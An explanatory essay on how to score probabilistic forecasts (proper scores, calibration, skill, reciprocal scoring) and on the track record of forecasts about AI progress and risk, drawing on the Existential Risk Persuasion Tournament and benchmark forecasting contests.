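Suppose a forecaster gives an 18% chance of 30 or more serious cyber incidents in Britain next year, and 31 occur. Her forecast wasn't necessarily wrong, because events with an 18% chance should happen almost one time in five. Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, consider it difficult, if not impossible, to judge a single probability usefully. To judge the forecaster fairly, we need many of her forecasts and a definition of "good".

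*What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) describes three ways a forecast can be good. A forecast is consistent if it matches what the forecaster believes, has quality if it matches what happens, and has value if it helps somebody make a better decision. Forecasts about AI often meet one of these standards and fail another.

### Consistency

Forecasters fully control whether they report what they believe, but other people can rarely check. In *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, Brooks and Doswell (1996) left consistency out of their study of temperature forecasts because they couldn't see the forecasters' judgements. The head of an AI company who expects mass layoffs may talk publicly about new jobs instead. A campaigner who puts the risk of an AI disaster at 5% may say 20% to get attention.

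Forecasters also misreport their beliefs when they leave out their uncertainty. Someone who sees a 40% chance of AGI by 2035 but writes "AGI won't arrive by 2035" has left out the substantial chance she gives to its arrival. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes Murphy's view that ignoring uncertainty is "an extreme form of inconsistency" and generally does the most damage to a forecast's quality and value.

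Competitions can reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose 50 people compete for one prize on a single question, and all of them believe the event is 70% likely. If everyone reports 70%, each has a 1 in 50 chance of winning. If one of them reports 100% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, so she has a 70% chance of winning. Organisers have designed prize rules to prevent this, but *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) shows that such rules can still reward misreporting when a forecaster thinks her rivals' answers contain information about the outcome.

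### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Forecasters measure quality by comparing many probabilities with what happened. The Brier score for one forecast is (X − p)², where p is the probability and X is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better for both, and a forecaster's overall score is the average over her forecasts.

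Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and seven of them happen. She gets 0.01 for each of the seven and 0.81 for each of the other three. The total is 2.5, so her Brier score, which is the average, is 0.25.

| Probability given each time | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite |

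The best score goes to the person who said 70%, and a short calculation shows why. If a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, her expected Brier score is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first term. The second is zero if p equals q and positive otherwise, so she gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes. Statisticians call such a score proper. When q is 0.7, the first term is 0.21, and the second adds 0.04 for a report of 90% and 0.01 for a report of 60%, as in the table. The logarithmic score is also proper.

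Some sensible-looking scores are improper, meaning that a forecaster can expect a better score by reporting a probability she doesn't believe. Suppose an organiser scores forecasts by the distance between the reported probability, p, and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p. This falls as p rises, so she gets her best expected score by reporting 100%. Bröcker and Smith find a similar fault in a linear score for quantities such as temperature. They argue that improper scores are unsuitable even when nobody is trying to influence the forecaster, because they can rank a worse forecast above the distribution that produced the outcomes.

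The two proper scores differ most for small probabilities, which matter in forecasts of AI disasters. If a disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance gets a Brier score of 0.98, and someone who gave it 0.01% gets 0.9998. Their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The logarithmic score separates the two forecasters much better, but if an event happens after a forecaster gave it 0%, her average becomes infinite, however good her other forecasts were.

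A proper score doesn't stop people from choosing easy questions. Even a forecaster who knows that an event has a 50% probability expects a Brier score of 0.25 on that question. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that someone with an average score of p(1 − p) protects it by skipping every question whose probability lies between p and 1 − p. To protect an average of 0.16, a forecaster should skip every question between 20% and 80%, even if she knows the exact probability. A ministry may most want help with those questions, so organisers should compare people on the same questions.

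### Calibration, discrimination and skill

Calibrated forecasters can still differ greatly in quality. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each forecast two groups of ten events, and nine events happen in the first group and five in the second.

| Forecaster | Forecast for first group | Forecast for second group | Brier score |
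|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% | 50% | 0.17 |
| Cara | 60% | 40% | 0.22 |

Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which events are more likely. Ben is calibrated and also tells the groups apart. Cara has the worst score, although she separates the groups as well as Ben does. If she has a long record, a user can learn to read her 60% as 90% and her 40% as 50%, which turns her forecasts into Ben's. No such correction can improve Ana's forecasts, because they don't separate the groups. Someone forecasting AI's effects with good discrimination can say which jobs AI will affect first, and others can adjust the probabilities if they are generally too cautious.

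A good score may also mean that the questions were easy. Forecasters allow for this by measuring skill, which is the improvement over a simple baseline:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error ÷ baseline's error)

The choice of baseline can greatly change how skilled a forecaster appears. Brooks and Doswell examined 590 forecasts of the day's highest temperature in Oklahoma City. The human forecasters were wrong by 2.80°F on average. Predicting the same temperature as the day before gave an average error of 6.62°F, so their skill, measured as the percentage reduction in error from the baseline, was 58%. The average of two computer forecasts had an error of 3.04°F, and against that baseline the human forecasters' skill was only 8%.

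"No change" is usually a weak baseline for AI. Suppose a forecaster predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon in early September would be 30 hours, and it turned out to be about 40. Her error was 10 hours. A forecast of no change would have been off by 35 hours, so her skill against that baseline was 71%, because she expected rapid progress. Extending the trend since 2024 would have been off by only 9 hours, so her skill against that baseline was −11%, meaning her forecast was slightly less accurate than the trend.

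### Quality without value

A forecast can have high quality but little value. A forecast-checking guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of predicting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. An example from AI forecasting is the 96% chance that more than 1,300 people on Metaculus together gave to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) agree with the 96% but think it means little for policy. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they doubt that exam results can even predict whether AI will replace workers.

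A forecast with a worse score can also lead to a better decision. Take the company that should buy protection against a cyberattack if the probability is above 10%, and suppose attackers hit 12% of such companies. A forecaster who says 9% for every company gets a Brier score of 0.107, and one who says 30% gets a worse score of 0.138. But a company that believes the first forecaster doesn't buy protection and loses $2.4 million on average, while one that believes the second pays $2 million for protection. Murphy noted that the relationship between a forecast's quality and its value is not linear, and that a forecast that is better by a single measure may not be more valuable.

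This doesn't justify exaggeration. A company with a threshold of 20% would waste money if it believed the 30% forecast.

### Judging forecasts before they resolve

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use the result, and a correct forecast of human extinction would leave nobody to score it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a conflict between rigour and relevance, because questions that resolve soon may not matter much and those that matter most may take decades to resolve. To judge such forecasts today, people have to test something other than the outcome.

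The most natural way to judge a long-range forecaster is by her accuracy on near-term questions. If she has predicted benchmark scores, company revenue and job losses well for five years, she has shown that she weighs evidence carefully and understands current trends. Whether this helps her make forecasts about 2050 depends on how long those trends and their causes last. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that nobody yet knows how quickly the link between early signs and distant outcomes fades. There may also be no link. Two people could predict every benchmark result correctly and still disagree about whether a superhuman AI system would obey its developers, because none of the benchmark results depended on that.

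Checking forecasts for logical coherence doesn't require knowing the outcomes. For example, the probability of AGI by 2040 can't be lower than the probability of AGI by 2030. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, that an AI catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening if it does, and that a catastrophe is impossible if it doesn't. Her probability of a catastrophe should be 0.5 × 0.2, or 10%. If she says 30% when asked directly, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

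If someone's forecasts are incoherent, a coherent set would get a better score whatever happens. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that an event will happen and, on a separate form, a 60% chance that it won't. One of these forecasts will get a Brier score of 0.16 and the other 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Saying 50% on both forms would give a total of 0.50, which is better because lower Brier scores are better. An organiser can therefore find some errors decades before the event. But a coherent forecaster may still be badly wrong. One person can give an event a 1% chance by 2030 and 2% by 2040, another can give it 60% and 80%, and both will pass a coherence check. A check also doesn't show which number to change. The person who gave both 10% and 30% for a catastrophe could fix the conflict by raising her probability of AGI, raising her estimate of the danger if it arrives, or lowering her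 direct answer.

### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts as a stand-in for the outcome. Organisers divide accurate forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. They can score the forecasts within days, even for a question about the next century. They hope that the best way to predict what careful people will say is to work out the true answer.

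In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. They asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. One group competed for accuracy prizes, a second competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that nobody would score its answers. The table gives the median results on a standardised scale, where lower numbers mean smaller errors.

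| Group | Central estimates | Full range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scoring against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring improved central estimates about as much as ordinary scoring did. It did worse when the researchers used each person's full range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of such methods, calls the loss of accuracy insignificant, which is true only of the central estimates. The weakness matters for AI risk, where forecasters care most about the extremes.

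In a second study, two teams of twelve forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 government policies would affect Covid deaths in the United States. The teams largely agreed, and the researchers think their advice holds up in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't choose.

Agreement between forecasters can come from laziness as well as knowledge. For example, three people who will win a prize if they give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century could all write zero. If two of them know that the third always does careful work, they have to do the work too in order to match the third's estimate. Rewarding forecasters for agreeing therefore depends on choosing conscientious people.

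A forecaster may also hide an unusual opinion. In the researchers' mathematical model, she cares about the truth with weight α and about matching the others with weight π, so her best report is:

(α × her own estimate + π × what she expects the others to say) ÷ (α + π)

If α is 1 and π is 3, and she believes 20% but expects the others to say 4%, she should report 8%. The model avoids this problem by assuming that her own estimate is also her best guess about theirs. That assumption no longer holds for AI risk, because FRI used reciprocal scoring in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and then published the medians. As Narayanan and Kapoor point out, anyone who enters a similar tournament now can start from those figures and change them slightly. Later groups may agree more closely without having learned anything.

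### Reviewing the reasoning

Readers can also judge the reasons behind a forecast. titotal's critique exposed weaknesses in the AI 2027 timelines model within months of its publication, years before anyone could have found them by scoring its forecasts.

The quality of an argument doesn't always match the accuracy of the forecast it supports, and reviewers may prefer arguments that sound like their own. Karger and colleagues propose a tournament that rewards explanations for improving other people's forecasts. If an explanation moves a reader from 50% to 70% and the event happens, her Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.09, and the explanation scores 0.16. If the event doesn't happen, her Brier score rises to 0.49 and the explanation scores −0.24. This rewards accuracy over persuasiveness, but it works only once the outcome is known. For extinction by 2100, organisers can measure only whether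 an argument changed people's minds.

### Are probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of human extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail here.

A forecaster can justify a forecast by pointing to similar past events, as car insurers do. For AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps to estimate whether developers will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. A forecaster can also use a tested theory. Astronomers estimate the risk from giant asteroids by counting thousands of small impacts and using physics to work out how often large ones occur and how much damage they do. AI risk depends on inventions and governments, for which no such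 theory exists. That leaves the forecaster's track record, but a good record on elections doesn't make someone reliable on very different questions, such as whether aliens will land next year.

The estimates also differ widely. In FRI's tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

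Narayanan and Kapoor add that scores can't be used to tell whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that, if true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing that the other forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

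These numbers are far higher than a fair comparison requires, because the calculation gives the two forecasters different questions. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and roughly 100,000 questions are enough with either score. The two forecasters disagree only about events rarer than 1%, which account for about 1,000 of those questions. Larger errors can be detected with fewer questions. If someone correctly gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, there is only about a 5% chance that none of them happens. Organisers could therefore detect a general habit of exaggerating small risks, but they still couldn't tell whether a person who is accurate about bank failures and earthquakes is also accurate about AI.

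They also argue that an unsure forecaster should report the top of her range, because the logarithmic score penalizes low estimates so heavily. But the logarithmic score is a proper score, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%, as they more or less concede in a footnote to the essay. The average is also the right number for calculating expected losses. Their concern about selection is stronger, because people who fear AI are more likely to join the communities that make these forecasts.

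The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) responds that the essay misunderstands Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief and so allows probabilities for unique events. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that such events can have probabilities. They object that a government can't justify costly rules to the public with numbers that nobody can explain.

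A reader raises a better objection in a comment on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. If the evidence is too weak to support a probability of catastrophe, it is hard to see how the same evidence supports that claim. They argue in advance that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to limit people's freedom. This is a political principle and not a finding about forecasts, and people harmed by a system the government chose not to restrict could reasonably reject it.

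In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts much of the criticism and suggests reporting ignorance separately. He imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen one star and two blank sides. He calls the share of sides known to have a star (1/6) the "belief" and the share that could have one (4/6) the "plausibility". Someone who gives a 25% chance of an AI catastrophe may have strong evidence on both sides, with a belief and a plausibility of 25%. Or they may know almost nothing, with a belief of 0.1% and a plausibility of 99.7%. Lohn wants policymakers to ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

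These questions would expose guesses that a single percentage hides. They wouldn't settle what to do, because a range from 0.1% to 99.7% includes almost every threshold at which a government might act. The experts' ratings of the strength of the evidence would also be subjective.

The essay is right that these probabilities aren't authoritative. Nobody can show that 3% is a better estimate than 0.38%, so a government shouldn't adopt an expensive policy just because one panel's median was above its threshold for acting. But the lack of a reliable estimate doesn't mean the risk is small, and a government that does nothing is also relying on a guess about how large it is.

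Officials can still use the estimates to check whether the disagreement affects a particular decision. Suppose a safety measure would remove the whole risk and is worth its cost if the probability is above 0.1%. The median superforecaster and at least three-quarters of the AI experts should support it, despite their widely different estimates. If the threshold is 5%, most superforecasters and experts should oppose it, but a minority of the experts should support it, and no track record can show who is right. If the measure would remove only a tenth of the risk, the 0.1% threshold rises to 1%, and the median superforecaster should no longer support it.

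## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Very few forecasts about AI have stated a probability and a deadline and later been checked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. One of the largest sets that researchers have checked comes from a 2022 tournament mainly about threats to human survival.

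### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and half were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change or catastrophic risk in general. FRI's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a process with four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, superforecasters and specialists then joined separate online groups. The two groups debated each other only later. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament, and FRI offered prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

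According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median specialist gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups differed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

Four months of argument hardly changed these numbers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially on questions about a future too distant for anyone to prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

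The debate may also have failed to bring the specialists and superforecasters together because of how the tournament was run. Participants who commented on FRI's announcement remembered waiting a week or more for replies and losing motivation. One commenter noted that 51% of the specialists dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A better-run debate might bring the groups together.

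The specialists weren't a neutral sample either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long taken extinction risk seriously. In a smaller study of 22 people, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. FRI chose the participants because they disagreed, so the study doesn't show how common such a gap is.

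The wording of a question may affect forecasts as much as who answers it. When FRI asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, but those participants had answered only one version of the question.

### How the tournament's near-term forecasts turned out

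By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was about when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

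| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. How much further depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the specialists', which is 65 times higher. But better language models raised all of these scores. If the four outcomes always happened together or not at all, each group would in effect have made one forecast. Using each group's lowest figure, that forecast would be 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the specialists, a ratio of less than four.

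The same groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress in one's own field.

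Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. Many of the questions involved rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both rules. On MATH, where the best score had recently jumped from 7% to 50%, a forecast of no change would have failed badly in most years.

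### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started an earlier test in August 2021. He paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. These are the results for the first year.

| Benchmark | Task | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
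| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | Recognising images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. They had not expected MATH scores to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast. Progress on the altered images, however, was slower than the forecasters expected.

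The MATH result depended on timing. Researchers published the 50.3% score on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If they had published it a day later, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Because the best score rises in jumps, its value on one date each year is weak evidence about whether forecasters are generally too cautious.

Forecasts improved in the second year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reviews the forecasts he made in July 2022, for which he had published his reasoning. The MATH result of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus community did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. When Steinhardt checked his reasoning, he found that he had listed most of the changes that raised the scores but had forgotten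 that larger models would also train on more data.

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus and himself first, then the AI specialists from FRI's tournament, then its superforecasters, and Hypermind last. The ranking is based on only two benchmarks. FRI hadn't asked its participants about 2023, so Steinhardt had to compare their 2024 forecasts with Metaculus' newer ones instead of with actual results. FRI later checked the forecasts and also found the specialists ahead of the superforecasters on both benchmarks.

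Private information complicates such comparisons. One person who entered both contests said he skipped the MMLU question because he knew GPT-4's score months before the public did. If others in his position answered it, some of the apparent skill at forecasting AI was advance knowledge.

### Newer panels and surveys

Forecasters sometimes predict AI benchmark scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's median forecasts with the actual scores at the end of 2025. The median was basically right for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and for the very difficult mathematics problems in FrontierMath. It was fairly close for OSWorld, in which AI operates a computer, and for SWE-bench Verified, but it was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Some respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts had stressed the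 benchmark's difficulty rather than extending its existing trend.

Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel made a larger error about LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark drawn from programming competitions. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert predicted a best score on the benchmark's hard problems of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted.

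The forecast was wrong, but the error is less dramatic than the percentages suggest. A reader pointed out that the set contained 15 problems, so 33% is five problems and 14% is about two. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more only about 5% of the time. But if ten equally good models tried independently, the chance of at least one solving five or more would be about 39%. The question counts the highest score, and developers keep releasing models, so luck can raise the result but not lower it.

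The panel also forecast what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which already exceeded the public's median with almost eight months of the year left.

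Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling about every seven months. If the 80% horizon grew at the same rate as the 50% horizon, it would reach 3.7 hours on METR's trend since 2019 and 5.8 hours on its trend since 2023. The median expert therefore forecast slightly slower growth than the slowest of METR's published trends. The question is open until the year ends, but the experts' median is almost certainly too low, because GPT-6 Astra reportedly completes week-long tasks half the time. Even if its 80% horizon is only a sixth of a 40-hour week, that is nearly seven hours.

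In older surveys, AI researchers predicted some advances too late and others too early. In Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey, the median date for AI writing a good high-school essay was 2026. Chatbots were writing passable ones by the end of 2022, although nobody formally tested them against the survey's criteria, which included getting high grades and passing plagiarism detectors. Respondents also expected robots to fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff by about 2022, but robots were still far too slow by then.

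### Forecasts that proved too fast

Some of the best-known forecasts about AI were far too optimistic. In 1957 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He had no measured trend to extend, only a handful of programs that proved theorems and solved puzzles. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig had thirty years of chess program ratings to work from when they correctly predicted in 1995 that a computer would beat the world champion.

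Predictions about driverless cars failed similarly, though the evidence was better. John Zimmer, a co-founder of the taxi company Lyft, said in 2016 that self-driving cars would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car. Waymo has carried paying passengers without a driver since 2020, but at first only around Phoenix.

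This delay happened mainly because the technology wasn't ready, not because customers or regulators were slow. The cars of 2020 couldn't drive safely without supervision on most roads, because a car has to cope with rare situations as well as ordinary traffic. Developers had overestimated how capable the cars would be. They also had money to raise, so their public forecasts may have been more optimistic than their private ones.

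In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. American hospitals now employ more radiologists than they did then and struggle to find enough. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been talking only about analysing images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software now detects some conditions on scans as well as specialists do, so his forecast was partly right about capability. His advice assumed that hospitals would need fewer radiologists as a result, but radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and patients have more scans every year.

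Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite another famous prediction, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47% of jobs were susceptible to automation in the coming decades. It can't be scored, because "susceptible" describes what machines could do, and Frey and Osborne didn't predict how many jobs would disappear by any date. Even so, people often treat it as a failed forecast of mass unemployment.

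More recent forecasters have also decided they expected too much. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher lowered their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Early in 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, revised in the opposite direction. Neither revision shows yet that the earlier forecast was wrong, because 2029 hasn't arrived.

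### Are capabilities underestimated and adoption overestimated?

Many people summarise this record by saying that forecasters underestimate what AI will be able to do and overestimate how quickly people will use it. The first claim fits language models since 2021, whose scores in mathematics, examinations and programming often rose faster than the median forecast. It doesn't fit driverless cars, laundry-folding robots, altered images or the claims of the 1960s.

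The evidence for the half about adoption is much weaker. It comes mostly from famous predictions by executives and researchers, and no large panel has published scored forecasts of adoption. ChatGPT is one counterexample, since few people predicted how quickly it would gain users.

Selective memory could produce the whole pattern even if forecasters had no bias. Suppose half of all wrong benchmark forecasts are too low and half are too high. If people remember 80% of the forecasts that were too low and 20% of those that were too high, then 80% of the errors they remember will be underestimates. For adoption, people may mostly remember overestimates, because a broken promise about a million robotaxis is more memorable than a cautious forecast that turned out too low.

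The choice of what to forecast also biases the record. Organisers usually pick benchmarks on which AI still does badly, because the others leave little room for improvement. The best score to date can't fall, so a forecast of little change can hardly be too high. Famous adoption forecasts have the opposite problem, because they predict that a technology with almost no users will take over a market, and such a forecast can hardly be too low.

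How accurate forecasts appear also depends on whose forecasts people check. AI 2027 predicted unusually fast progress, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later found that 2025 fell short of their scenario. FRI's median panelists expected slower progress than occurred over roughly the same period. Someone could cite either case alone to claim that forecasters in general are biased in one direction.

A fair test would ask the same people, at the same time, about a capability and its use. For example, they could predict the share of scans that software reads as accurately as a specialist and the number of radiologists that hospitals employ. The organisers would publish every question before anyone answered and report all the results. Until someone does this, a forecaster has some reason to raise a panel's median forecast for a language-model benchmark if the panel hasn't already allowed for recent trends,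 but little reason to lower an adoption forecast automatically.

### How much independent evidence there is

Counting resolved questions overstates the evidence they provide, because results with a common cause overlap, just as forecasts from a shared source do. By the same formula, if each pair of the four AI results from FRI's tournament has a correlation of 0.7, the four count as about 1.3 independent results. Adding six more questions of the same kind would raise this only to 1.4. Steinhardt's contests and the tournament both used MATH and MMLU, so their agreement is partly the same surprise counted twice. Organisers would learn more from questions whose results have different causes, such as questions about robot performance, hospital purchases and court cases about AI.

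Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. On AI, the specialists' advantage over superforecasters comes mainly from a few years in which language models improved quickly. A group that always expected rapid progress would have forecast well in those years without any particular insight, though it would have done badly on driverless cars in 2016. Both groups would also have to forecast through a slowdown to show whether the specialists understand AI better or are just more optimistic about it.

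### Forecasts for ten years or more

Most of the scored AI forecasts covered less than three years. In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found very little he could use. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1967, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that the problem of artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation", but nobody can say exactly when that period ended or what would have counted as "substantially" solved.

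Muehlhauser found other obstacles to judging past forecasts, even clearly worded ones. The data needed to check a forecast may no longer exist. Few forecasters gave probabilities, so a reader can't tell a firm prediction from a guess. There is often no simple baseline to compare forecasts with, and without one, a correct forecast may only mean that the question was easy. Forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, so poor results don't show how well people could do if they tried.

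In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century, and their list is specific enough for a rough check. When Richard Albright asked a panel to judge it in 2002, the panel decided that fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. A long, steady fall in the cost of computing probably helped, which is encouraging for forecasts of AI's inputs. The result is less encouraging for forecasts of AI's effects, because Kahn and Wiener mostly named devices rather than predicting how they would change society.

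Philip Tetlock and colleagues (2023) had better data, because in 1988 and 1997 Tetlock had asked experts to estimate the probability that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons or change their borders within 5, 10 and 25 years. Both events are rare, which made the test favourable to long-range forecasting. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons but not at predicting border changes, even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster for border changes as the forecasts looked further ahead.

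The specialists' lead over generalists depended on a few events. Tetlock and colleagues recalculated the scores for alternative histories and found that the lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. AI is also a much less favourable subject for long-range forecasting, because it changes quickly and forecasters don't have decades of similar cases to draw on. Still, the study suggests checking whether specialists beat generalists on short-range questions about a topic before trusting them on long-range ones.

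### Does short-range accuracy carry over?

FRI's tournament allows only part of that check. The organisers compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. People who had forecast well in the short run were about as worried as the rest, so a government can't settle the argument about AI risk by listening to the most accurate forecasters.

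A modest relationship could still produce a correlation near zero, because scores on 38 questions depend a lot on luck. If luck accounts for three-quarters of the variance in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15, which is barely distinguishable from zero with some 170 people.

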